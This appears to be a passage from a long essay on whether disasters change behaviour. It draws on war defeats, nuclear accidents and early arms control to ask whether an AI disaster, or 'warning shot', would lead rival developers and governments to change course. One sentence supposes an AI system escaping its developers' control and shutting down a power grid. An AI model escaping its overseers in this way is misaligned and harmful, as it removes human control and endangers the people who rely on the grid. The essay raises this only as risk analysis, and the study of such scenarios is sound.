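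The army had in fact lost. Its spring offensive in France had failed, and since July the Allies had driven it back and taken hundreds of thousands of prisoners. Ludendorff demanded an armistice a month before sailors at Kiel mutinied and set off the revolution that removed the Kaiser, so the revolution cannot have caused his demand. But he told his staff that he had asked the Kaiser to bring the politicians he blamed for Germany's position into government, so that they would have to make the peace. Hindenburg advised the armistice delegation to accept the terms even if it could not improve them. The delegation signed under the leadership of a civilian, Matthias Erzberger, whom nationalists murdered in 1921.

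According to the stab-in-the-back myth, the German army had never lost on the battlefield, and socialists, republican politicians and Jews had betrayed it at home. Hindenburg endorsed the story in November 1919, telling a parliamentary inquiry that an English general had said the army was "stabbed in the back". Voters elected him president in 1925, and in 1933 he appointed Hitler chancellor.

Someone who believed the myth had no reason to think the war had been a mistake. If traitors had caused the defeat, Germany needed to deal with them before the next war. Far Outliers' *Path to Unconditional Surrender* (2025) describes avoiding any repetition of 1918 as a core aim within Nazism.

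But the myth alone did not take Germany back to war. German governments accepted the country's new western border by treaty in 1925, and the Nazis won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928. They reached 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. This fits Zabad's argument in *The Aftermath of Defeats in War Between Revenge and Recovery* that humiliation leads to an aggressive policy only under certain conditions, depending on whether the nation has an inflated image of itself, how strong its political parties are, and what opportunities other countries leave open to it.

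### How losers explain their losses

*The Culture of Defeat*, by the German historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch, looks for a common pattern in the American South after 1865, France after 1871 and Germany after 1918. He described the pattern in an interview, *The Losers* (Najafi, Worthington and Schivelbusch, 2003). Depression gives way surprisingly soon to a kind of euphoria, which he calls dreamland. The losers overthrow their old rulers and blame them for the defeat, and the enemy briefly seems almost like an ally who helped to remove them. The mood turns when the victor does not go home or makes heavy demands. People then begin to tell stories in which the victor was a barbarian and the losers were the more civilised side.

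Schivelbusch also told Najafi and colleagues that losers forget with astonishing ease what they fought for. White Southerners did not seriously resist the abolition of slavery, the French stopped asking for a border on the Rhine, and Germany gave up building a fleet to rival Britain's. But a country can drop one aim and take up another just as dangerous. Hitler cared less about a world navy than the Kaiser had, and set out to conquer eastern Europe instead.

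Losers also copy winners, though mainly their technology and organisation. After 1871, the French reformed their army and schools along Prussian lines. Levy calls this simple learning, and it may make the next war easier to fight.

France also shows that people can fully admit a defeat and still want revenge. It declared war on Prussia in July 1870, expecting a quick victory, and within seven weeks the Prussians had captured its emperor, Napoleon III. A new republic fought on until Paris, besieged and starving, surrendered the following January. The victors proclaimed a German Empire in the palace of Versailles and took Alsace and part of Lorraine. Nobody in France could deny the defeat, but people disagreed about its cause. The Nation's review of Schivelbusch's book describes republicans who blamed monarchy and religion, and devout Catholics who saw the defeat as God's punishment for secularisation.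 A military court blamed a traitor, convicting Marshal Achille Bazaine in 1873 for surrendering his army at Metz.

France wanted revenge, or *revanche*, but did not attack Germany, which was stronger and had allies. The two countries stayed at peace for 43 years, until Germany declared war in 1914. France directed some of its ambition overseas. Léon Gambetta, a leading republican and advocate of revenge, came to think that Algeria could make up for Alsace. In 1881 France took control of Tunisia, with the encouragement of the German chancellor, Bismarck. According to a summary by ISSF, a forum for reviews of security research, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that France wanted to prove it was still a great power and chose a target it could defeat. France had other reasons to want Tunisia, including rivalry with Italy, so humiliation probably explains only part of the decision.

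The Nation criticizes Schivelbusch for writing as if memory acted by itself, when politicians and economic interests decided which memories prevailed. Black Southerners, for example, celebrated the war that white Southerners mourned as a noble "Lost Cause". According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book itself describes pre-war elites steering the myths to keep power. If so, how a country explains a disaster depends heavily on whether the people responsible for it are still in charge.

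### Unconditional surrender

Franklin Roosevelt had watched the peacemaking of 1918–19 as assistant secretary of the navy, and he did not want to repeat it. At the end of a conference with Churchill in Casablanca in January 1943, he announced that the Allies would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. A State Department committee had been discussing unconditional surrender since the previous spring, although Roosevelt later said that the phrase had simply come to him.

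Roosevelt explained his reasoning most directly to reporters in Hawaii. "Practically all Germans deny the fact they surrendered in the last war," he said, according to *Excerpts from the Press Conference in Honolulu* (Roosevelt, 1944), but "this time they are going to know it". The next month he said that the Allies would occupy both Germany and Japan even if they surrendered before anyone crossed their borders. Dominion's *Germany and Japan* (1944), a New Zealand newspaper report, adds that he said Germany would not escape the occupation it had avoided in 1918. Allied troops had in fact occupied the Rhineland until 1930, but they had left most of the country and its government alone.

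The policy had other purposes. FDR Library's *Casablanca Conference* (2013) presents the announcement as a way to ease Stalin's disappointment that there would be no early invasion of northwest Europe. A critical account from HistoryNet adds that Roosevelt was under attack at home for a deal with Admiral Darlan, a French collaborator with the Nazis. These reasons help explain the timing of the announcement, but the experience of 1918 better explains why Roosevelt kept to the policy for the rest of the war.

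Critics of the demand for unconditional surrender thought it would prolong the war. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda chief, was delighted, because he could now tell Germans that they had nothing to gain by giving up. Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief in Switzerland, at first saw some value in the demand. The History Reader's *Unconditional Surrender* describes how his anti-Nazi contacts persuaded him that it discouraged the German opposition. Stalin told Roosevelt that the vague threat united the German people.

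The policy of unconditional surrender may have cost the plotters against Hitler some support, though nobody can show that a coup would otherwise have succeeded. HistoryNet suggests that the policy kept generals from joining a coup, and quotes Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben as saying after Casablanca that no honourable man could now lead the Germans into such a situation. But Witzleben did join the plot of July 1944, and the Nazis hanged him for it. General Alfred Jodl also gave unconditional surrender as a reason for staying out, but he said so while on trial for his life at Nuremberg.

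A successful coup could also have recreated the problem Roosevelt wanted to avoid. The plotters hoped to negotiate a peace while German armies were still in the field, as Ludendorff had. Hitler's followers would then have had a real conspiracy to blame for the defeat. The Allies therefore had to choose between ending the war sooner and making its result harder to dispute, and the second meant many more deaths.

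### Germany after 1945

In May 1945 nobody could credibly tell Germans that their army was undefeated. Soviet soldiers had taken Berlin street by street, Hitler was dead, and generals rather than civilians signed the surrender. In June the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took supreme authority over the country and divided it into occupation zones.

Germans changed their conduct sooner than their opinions. In American surveys of their occupation zone in the late 1940s, about half of the respondents agreed that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. Former officers promoted a new myth that the regular army had fought honourably and left the crimes to the Nazis. Many people still did not think the whole Nazi project was wrong, but they could not act on their views while foreign armies ran the country.

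The Allies had tried to restrain Germany after 1918 as well. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and barred its troops from the Rhineland. Hitler openly broke the army limit in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and neither France nor Britain used force to stop him. After 1945, the occupiers stayed. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it rearmed inside NATO, with allied troops on its soil. The arrangement also brought it large benefits, including protection from the Soviet Union and access to western European markets. By the time the country could have considered an independent military policy, most of its citizens had grown up with little reason to want one.

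### Japan: defeat, occupation and protection

Japan has also avoided war since 1945. Three changes in the seven years after its defeat may help explain this, along with the shock of defeat that people often credit. American forces occupied the country until 1952 and abolished its army and navy. A new constitution, which General MacArthur's staff drafted in about a week in February 1946, renounced war. And under a treaty signed in 1951, the United States took on most of Japan's defense.

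The first years of peace are therefore weak evidence of what the Japanese had learned, because they had no forces to fight with. The period after 1950 is more informative, because the United States now wanted Japan to rearm. When the Korean War began, MacArthur ordered the government to create a police reserve of 75,000 men, and American negotiators soon pressed for a much larger army. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida resisted, citing the cost, the constitution and public opinion. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation that covers 137 military occupations between 1815 and 2003 and examines this one closely, counts rearmament among the American demands that Japanese politicians resisted. Japan's restraint in this period thus came partly from the Japanese.

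The public went further than Yoshida did. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament, and enormous crowds protested, many of them afraid that the alliance would drag Japan into another war. Kishi had to resign. Japan had not replaced all its old leaders, since Kishi had been a minister in Tojo's wartime cabinet and the emperor had stayed on the throne.

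Defeat probably gave Japan a lasting aversion to war, but American protection made that aversion easier to act on. Yoshida could put the economy first because the United States was guarding the country against the Soviet Union and China. Without that protection, the same public might have accepted a large army, and perhaps nuclear weapons. Japan never had to choose between its aversion to war and its security, so we can't tell from its history how much the defeat would have achieved alone.

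### Egypt from 1967 to 1979

No occupying power forced Egypt to change its policy after its defeat in 1967. That June, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a morning and took the Sinai peninsula within days. President Gamal Abdel Nasser at first claimed that American and British aircraft had joined the attack. He resigned, returned a day later after huge demonstrations in his favour, and removed his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Egypt kept its policy of confronting Israel. It rebuilt its army with Soviet help and by 1969 was fighting along the Suez Canal again.

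Anwar Sadat, who became president when Nasser died in 1970, told a United Nations mediator early in 1971 that Egypt was ready for a peace agreement if Israel withdrew. Israel refused to return to the old border. In October 1973 Sadat attacked, planning only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land and force negotiations. Israel was winning by the end, but Egyptians remembered the crossing as a victory that restored their honour, and Israelis no longer felt sure they could hold Sinai easily.

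Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 and signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Israel gave back all of Sinai, both sides accepted limits on their forces near the border, and an international force of observers still checks that they comply. The United States backed the treaty with large amounts of aid to both countries. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, but his successor kept the peace.

The defeat of 1967 may have helped persuade Sadat that Egypt could not regain Sinai by force alone, but he did not give up Egypt's claim to it, and he got it back. The peace owes at least as much to Egypt's partial success in the 1973 war, which gave Israel a reason to bargain, and to a settlement that left Egypt better off than another war would have.

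### Do defeated states fight again?

*The Consequences of Humiliation* (Barnhart, 2020) argues that Germany's reaction to its defeat in 1918 was part of a broader pattern. *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews of the book, reports that defeated states were 42 percent more likely than others to start a conflict in the following ten years. If an undefeated state had a 20 percent chance of starting one, for example, a defeated state would have a chance of about 28 percent. These conflicts include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

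States that fight and lose may be more quarrelsome than states that stay at peace. A later article, *The Consequences of Defeat* (Barnhart, 2021), partly addresses this problem by comparing recently defeated states with states that had won or drawn. The defeated states also started more disputes than this group, often with weaker countries that had played no part in the defeat. Barnhart argues that they were trying to restore their status and confidence. Michael Masterson, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, cautions that defeat also changes a country's economy, politics and military doctrine, so the statistics cannot show that humiliation was the cause.

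Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, studied how long peace lasted between the same two states after 2,973 disputes from 1816 to 2001. Peace was most stable when one side had imposed the settlement. Once they accounted for the type of settlement, it made no significant difference who had won or whether anyone had.

The most lasting peace seems to come when the victor replaces the loser's government. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) found this for wars between 1914 and 2001. The effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement had almost no effect. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) similarly finds that states were less likely to fight again if their conquerors had replaced the government or abolished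 the state, and that their later disputes tended to be with countries other than the victor. It attributes this partly to such states losing the means to fight, which suggests that some of the peace is temporary.

These findings are compatible, since a country can leave its conqueror alone and bully a weaker neighbour, as France did after 1871. It is harder to tell whether they show that countries learn from defeat. Victors can impose a government only on an enemy they have beaten completely, so the statistics cannot easily separate the effects of the new government from those of the total defeat. The best-known successes, Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945, also had American protection and a common enemy in the Soviet Union.

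### Conditions for lasting change

An undeniable defeat seems to help change a country's conduct, because it rules out the claim that the army could have won, but it is not enough. The American South lost as completely as any side in these examples, with Union armies on its soil, and still turned its defeat into the myth of the Lost Cause. Egyptians knew in 1967 that they had lost Sinai, and concluded that they needed a better army.

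What people blame for a defeat therefore matters as much as the scale of the loss. A country has a reason to change course when its people blame the policy, and much less reason when they blame traitors, incompetent generals or bad luck. Japanese who held their military leaders responsible for the war were partly excusing themselves, but blaming those leaders still discredited their aims. New leaders can blame the old policy more easily because they do not have to condemn their own decisions. But they do not always change course. Sadat was a new leader when he went to war, and the French republic that replaced Napoleon III kept fighting the Prussians for months.

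The clearest difference between Germany's two defeats is that after 1945 outside powers maintained the change long enough for the public to accept it. Egypt's treaty similarly helped maintain a change through money, observers and the return of land. In Germany and Japan, all the conditions were met at about the same time, so we cannot tell from their history which were necessary.

A government that had suffered an AI disaster could meet some of these conditions by itself. It could admit that its policy was at fault, and voters or a rival faction could replace the people responsible. However, no outside power is going to occupy the United States or China and supervise its laboratories for seven years. A verified treaty might make the change last without an occupation, but people who hope for a warning shot are counting on the change to produce the treaty.

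## How onlookers explain another's disaster

A country that loses a war has to live with the result, however it explains the defeat, but an onlooker can decide that another's disaster doesn't apply to it. Safety researchers call this distancing: onlookers explain the disaster by features they don't share, so they see no lesson in it for themselves. An onlooker doing the same thing has a reason to stop only if it believes the cause was shared, endangering everyone who does it, rather than local to the party that failed.

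### A fire in a clean room

The standard account of distancing is Cook and Woods's *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), which examines a fire at a large factory making high-technology products. The fire broke out while workers were maintaining a machine in the clean room. Safety systems detected it, shut off the flow of chemicals and put it out. The factory was well run by almost any standard.

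The company had already had a similar fire at a plant in another country. Staff at the factory knew about it but changed nothing, because they thought the workers at the other plant were less skilled and less careful. After the factory had its own fire, workers on another shift likewise blamed the poorer skills of the crew that had been on duty, although both shifts used the same machines. Managers and safety officers also took a narrow view of what had gone wrong.

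Some of the differences people mentioned may have been real. Any two workplaces differ in some way, so anyone looking for a difference will find one. But a difference matters only if it would have prevented the accident, and greater skill does not make a chemical less flammable. A single case can't show how common distancing is.

Hindsight makes it easier for onlookers to distance themselves from the victim. *Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, discusses how knowing the outcome affects whom people blame for an error. A shortcut that looked normal before an accident looks reckless afterward. The onlooker knows how the victim's shortcuts turned out but not how its own will, so it tends to overestimate how much more careful it is than the victim was.

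### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is a good test because the world's operators have watched three major accidents in other countries. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

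According to later accounts, Anatoly Aleksandrov, the physicist who led the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said that an accident like Three Mile Island could happen only under capitalism, where companies put profit before safety. His explanation concerned the economic system rather than the machinery. Soviet nuclear power relied on two main types of reactor, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The WWER used pressurised water, as the reactor at Three Mile Island did, while the RBMK was a very different graphite reactor. Soviet engineers could fairly say that they could learn little from the accident about the physics of the RBMK, but not that this was also true of the WWER. Operators can misread their instruments in either type.

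Confidence in the RBMK reactor lasted until one exploded at Chernobyl. In *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, a Soviet magazine article about the town beside the plant, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin said that people and nature were completely safe, and that even if the incredible happened, automatic systems would shut the reactor down in seconds.

Some dissidents in the Soviet bloc, who unlike the officials had no nuclear programme to defend, did see a common danger. Motyl and Karatnycky's *The Soviet Syndrome* (1979) describes documents that dissidents circulated after Three Mile Island. They did not oppose nuclear power as such, but they wanted people living near nuclear plants to know how the plants worked and how safe they were. One plant in Czechoslovakia had already had two mishaps.

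Other governments took more interest. The Option Space, a blog that compares possible AI warning shots with earlier disasters, reports that France and the Netherlands sent observers and West Germany planned safety meetings. In Japan the public reacted intensely while officials stayed calm. Many countries improved their operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979, American companies that had not had the accident founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because another accident anywhere in the country could have ruined them all. These onlookers learned from the accident how to run reactors more safely, and France, which had sent observers, kept building them.

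### Chernobyl

After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, Western officials also distanced themselves from it. An interviewer in *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership* (Medvedev, 1986) summed up the official reaction, and much of the press's, as "everything is entirely different over there". People called the design primitive and suspected poor workmanship. Walter Marshall, who ran the electricity generating board in England and Wales, pointed out that British engineers had examined the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in the 1970s and found it unacceptable.

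Marshall had a good case. The RBMK used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled away, the reaction could speed up. In most Western reactors, water both sustains the reaction and carries away the heat, so losing it slows the reaction down. The RBMK's control rods could also briefly increase the power as they entered the core, and it had no full containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. An American operator would have been right to conclude that its reactor could not explode in the same way.

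The United States government did act where the resemblance was closer, as an onlooker should if it is looking for shared causes rather than excuses. It had a large graphite reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, that was cooled by water and had no full containment building. The government shut the reactor for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it, although a falling need for plutonium also contributed to that decision.

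Other parts of the accident had less to do with the reactor's design. The operators were trying to finish a delayed test, had switched off safety systems and did not understand the state the reactor was in. Oconnor, writing in the Harvard student newspaper, thought Americans were fooling themselves about such failings. She argued in *It Can Happen Here* that their government had been just as stingy with information about Three Mile Island and was about as lax on safety. She was wrong to suggest that the same disaster could happen in America, but an American plant could still have a different serious accident.

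The official explanation changed, too. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules. In 1992 the IAEA's advisory group put much more of the blame on the design. Both explanations reassured Western operators, but only the first reassured the people who ran other RBMKs. A few of them resisted the idea that the design was at fault. In March 1992 the director of the RBMK plant at Sosnovy Bor, near St Petersburg, joined other officials in a newspaper letter disputing Swedish warnings about reactors of this type. Green Left's *Russian nuclear accident not likely to be the last* reports that the plant released radioactive gas in an accident six days later.

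Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission studied Chernobyl and reported in 1987 that a similar accident was practically inconceivable in Japan and that its safety rules needed no urgent change. It was right about the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, but Japanese regulators were also confident about dangers unrelated to that design. In their 1990 design guide, they wrote that plants need not plan for a long loss of all electric power, because engineers would soon repair the power lines or the backup generators.

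### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. This time foreign operators could not easily blame the design, because General Electric had developed it in the United States, where 23 reactors had the same type of containment. But the operators could point to the tsunami, since few plants elsewhere faced that risk.

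A task force of the American nuclear regulator concluded that summer that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that its reactors could keep running. But it recognised that a flood, storm or earthquake could cut off a plant's power even without a tsunami. The regulator ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power, and the companies bought portable pumps and generators. In February 2012 the regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia by four votes to one. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against, objecting that the regulator was acting as if Fukushima had never happened.

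Germany drew a different conclusion from the same accident. Chancellor Angela Merkel, a physicist who had extended the lives of German reactors the year before, closed eight of the country's seventeen and set a date for closing the rest. She told parliament that Fukushima had shown that even a high-technology country like Japan could not control the risks safely. She evidently regarded the Japanese as careful, so she could not blame carelessness. But the accident probably would not have had the same effect without Germany's strong anti-nuclear movement and the important state election her party faced two weeks after the tsunami.

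Japan's investigators made it easier for other countries to distance themselves from the Fukushima accident. In 2012 a parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and found that the operator and regulators had failed to take precautions they knew about. Its chairman wrote in the English edition that the disaster was "Made in Japan", with roots in habits such as reluctance to question authority. This was honest self-criticism, but a foreign regulator could conclude from it that the problem was Japanese culture.

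### How far one disaster should change a belief

An onlooker that distances itself from another project's disaster may be reasoning soundly. Suppose that before the disaster, it saw a 10 percent chance of a shared cause that would give any project, careful or not, a 20 percent chance of disaster. Without a shared cause, it put the chance of disaster at 1 percent for a careful project and 20 percent for a careless one.

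If the onlooker is certain that the victim was careful, the news is alarming. The chance that there was a shared cause and it produced a disaster is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The chance that there was no shared cause and a careful project failed anyway is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The onlooker should therefore raise its belief in a shared cause to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or about 69 percent.

An onlooker that is certain the victim was careless should keep its belief in a shared cause at 10 percent, however many people died. A careless project has a 20 percent chance of disaster whether or not there is a shared cause, so the disaster is not evidence either way.

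Most onlookers will be less certain. Suppose this onlooker was 80 percent sure beforehand that the victim was careless. Without a shared cause, it would have put the probability of a disaster at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162. Its belief in a shared cause then rises only to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9 × 0.162), or about 12 percent. If it had given carelessness a 20 percent chance, its belief would still rise only to 32 percent, so even a modest suspicion of carelessness removes most of what an onlooker would otherwise learn from the disaster.

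On the same numbers, the onlooker, which believes its own project is careful, puts that project's risk at 2.9 percent before the disaster. Afterward, it should raise the estimate to 3.3 percent if it was 80 percent sure that the victim was careless, and few governments would give up a race over that. If it was sure that the victim was careful, it should raise the estimate to about 14 percent.

Further disasters raise an onlooker's belief in a shared cause, but slowly. If the onlooker is 80 percent sure each time that the new victim was careless, and looks only at the disasters, its belief reaches about 48 percent after ten of them. One disaster at a project it considers careful raises that belief more than those ten do.

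All these calculations are correct given what the onlooker believes about the victim, so better reasoning would not help an onlooker that is wrong about the victim. In practice, these beliefs may also depend on the conclusion the onlooker wants to reach. An onlooker that has invested a lot in its own project has a reason to decide that the victim was careless, and in hindsight it can usually find some evidence for this.

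### What accident statistics show

Researchers have tried to measure learning from failure in industries that keep good records. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit, from 1957 to 2004, by organisations in nine countries. Of these, 426 failed. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study in strategy+business, reports that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. It also reports that after a year organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, after three years an organisation would still have about 70 percent of what it had learned from a failure and 4 percent of what it had learned from a success.

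These results concern an organisation's own failures, so they support the claim that suffering a disaster teaches a lot, but they don't show what onlookers learn. Studies of railways do cover onlookers, and they count against the claim that onlookers learn little. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) used data on American freight railways from 1975 to 2001 and found that the companies learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own. But they did so through outside agencies that investigated the accidents and recommended changes, and through regulators that imposed new rules. An earlier analysis of the largest of these railways, *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, found that a company benefited more from others' experience when its own accident rate was far from its target.

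A similar pattern seems to hold for airlines. In *No Firm Is an Island*, a later study of a worldwide sample of large airlines between 1981 and 2011, Madsen and Desai found that how fast airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored the industry. An airline cannot easily ignore a crash abroad if its regulator grounds the same model of aircraft at home.

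The usual method in this research can show learning from failure where none occurred. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested it on sets of random data, each containing 1,000 events with a 1 percent chance of failure, in which nobody could have learned anything. The method reported significant effects in more than 99 percent of the sets. This can happen because, when events are grouped by the number of failures that came before them, only the final event in each group except the last is a failure. Failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate and less likely after each failure, as if people had learned from it. The paper lists the rocket study and the 2007 railway study among those that used similar methods. Using a method that avoids the problem, it found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplants.

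This makes the exact figures for rockets hard to trust, since the error tends to make it look as if an organisation learns from its own failures. The other results could still be right, because their models include further controls that may weaken the error.

### Why surgeons learned from their colleagues

A study of heart surgeons offers the strongest challenge to the idea that people learn only from their own disasters. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years, starting soon after the introduction of a difficult new bypass operation in which the heart keeps beating. They analysed 6,516 operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, as about 3 percent did. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals,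 and general improvement over time.

Surgeons did worse after their own failures and slightly better after their colleagues' failures. For a patient who would otherwise have a 3 percent risk of death, one more past death among the surgeon's own patients was associated with a risk of about 3.5 percent, and one more among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital with a risk of about 2.9 percent. Colleagues' successes made no measurable difference.

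KC and colleagues attribute this to how people assign blame. Surgeons tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, so they see nothing to correct. But they tend to blame a colleague's failure on what the colleague did, which gives them something to avoid. The data cannot confirm this explanation, because they do not show what surgeons thought or even what they knew about one another's operations.

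If the explanation is right, surgeons learned from their colleagues' failures because they blamed the colleagues. Cook and Woods's factory workers also blamed the people involved, but learned nothing. The difference may be that a surgeon who sees exactly what a colleague did wrong can avoid doing it, while "those workers are careless" gives nobody anything to change. In both cases, blaming the person keeps people from doubting the activity itself. The surgeons got better at the operation, but the study does not test whether a colleague's failure led anyone to conclude that the operation was too dangerous to perform, and the argument about AI depends on that kind of conclusion.

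Distance also mattered, since KC and colleagues found no significant effect when they added the failures of surgeons at other hospitals to their analysis. Surgeons at the same hospital share equipment and staff, can discuss a death in detail, and have less reason than competitors to hide one. Rival AI developers resemble surgeons at different hospitals more than surgeons at the same one.

The evidence on colleagues is also fairly weak, because the effect of their failures passed only a lenient significance test, one that a chance result would pass one time in ten. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticizes this study too, although the error it describes would make a surgeon's own failures look helpful, and here they looked harmful. Later research complicates the finding about surgeons' own failures. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, reports on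 more than 300 heart surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018, who improved with their first failures and got worse only after many.

### What could move an onlooker

In the worked example, the onlooker changes its belief most when it has to give up the idea that the victim was careless. An open investigation can bring this about if it shows that competent people followed sensible procedures and failed anyway. The Americans published the details of Three Mile Island, so foreign engineers could study them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* (1980) contrasted this with the secrecy of the Soviet and British programmes. Tony Benn, a former British energy minister, complained that he had learned from the news of leaks at the Windscale nuclear site. Secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union's own operators. An RBMK near Leningrad had damaged part of its core in 1975, and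 tests at another plant in 1983 had exposed the problem with the control rods, but nobody had properly explained either event to the people running Chernobyl.

An investigation may also show that the victim was careless, in which case onlookers should relax. Even a good investigation doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The NTSB, the independent American safety board that investigates train accidents, has no power to make rules. According to The Independent's *Huge number of train accidents due to regulators ignoring safety recs*, the railway regulator carried out only 5 of the board's 81 recommendations between 2015 and 2024. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the board blamed a fatal derailment partly on the lack of rules for replacing track and limiting inspectors' workloads. The board had repeatedly asked for both kinds of rule after earlier accidents.

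A similar near miss at home is harder to explain away, because an onlooker usually thinks its own project is careful. In the example, a near miss at home would be as alarming as a disaster at a careful rival if the onlooker took it as seriously, but onlookers often don't. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little about the foam. A few months later foam struck Columbia, which broke up on its return and killed its crew of seven. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes Desai's explanation that NASA had regarded the first flight as a success. Nuclear operators had a similar chance to learn before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio,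 and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

People seem to learn more from near misses when someone outside the organisation collects reports of them. American pilots can report theirs in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. Kelley (2025) notes that more than a dozen countries have similar programmes for aviation. American railways have been much slower to take part in a version designed for them.

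Onlookers' prior opinion of the victim may matter most, and it is the hardest factor to change after a disaster. Western officials easily dismissed an accident in the Soviet Union, but Merkel found it harder to dismiss one in Japan. A disaster at an AI developer known for caution should therefore worry its competitors more than the same disaster at one known for recklessness. But rivals seldom think so well of each other. Americans could blame a Chinese disaster on secrecy, and the Chinese could blame an American one on the pursuit of profit, as Soviet officials did in 1979.

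## Which catastrophes have led to international agreements

No government could dismiss the danger shown at Hiroshima, because an atomic bomb would have done the same to Moscow or New York. But this did not quickly lead rivals to agree on controlling nuclear weapons. Governments seriously discussed international control after August 1945, but the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb, and the superpowers did not agree to limit their nuclear testing until 1963. Some later catastrophes led to treaties within months, though most of those treaties required much less of the countries that signed them.

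### What Hiroshima taught Moscow

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order creating a special committee to run all Soviet work on uranium. The order (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945) put Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police, in charge. His committee had to find uranium at home and abroad, build factories to process it, and produce an atomic bomb. Beria also took over spying on foreign atomic projects. Nobody outside the programme could ask about its work without special permission. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

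Hiroshima does not explain all of this haste. The Soviets already had a small project, spies had told Stalin about the American one, and he seems to have ordered his officials to hurry in July, when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him at Potsdam. The end of the war also freed people and money. Still, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the use of the bomb sped up the Soviet project and led Britain to restart its own, even though Britain was an American ally and had little reason to fear an American attack.

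The bombing had given governments a reason to want the bomb as well as to fear it. Suppose a government values having an atomic bomb at 100 and expects a project to build one to cost 40, with a 30 percent chance of success. The project is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so the government does not start it. After a rival destroys a city with a single bomb, the government raises its estimate of the chance to 90 percent, and the project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50. The same news gives the government a reason to want all countries to give up the bomb, but until they do, being without one looks worse than before.

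The Chernobyl accident was different because it didn't reveal a capability that other governments would want. An AI disaster could resemble either event. For example, if a system escaped its developers' control and shut down a country's power grid, other governments might see it as a potential weapon.

### The Baruch Plan

Hiroshima also helped the people who wanted cooperation. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, to little effect. After August 1945, proposals for international control became common. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created in January 1946.

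In March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, produced a detailed plan. Its technical advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any national plant doing such work would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was making fuel or bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended more on openness and joint security measures than on immediate punishment, so the plan needed American and Soviet cooperation.

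Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. On 14 June 1946, he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

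Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing weapons within three months, and work out the controls afterward.

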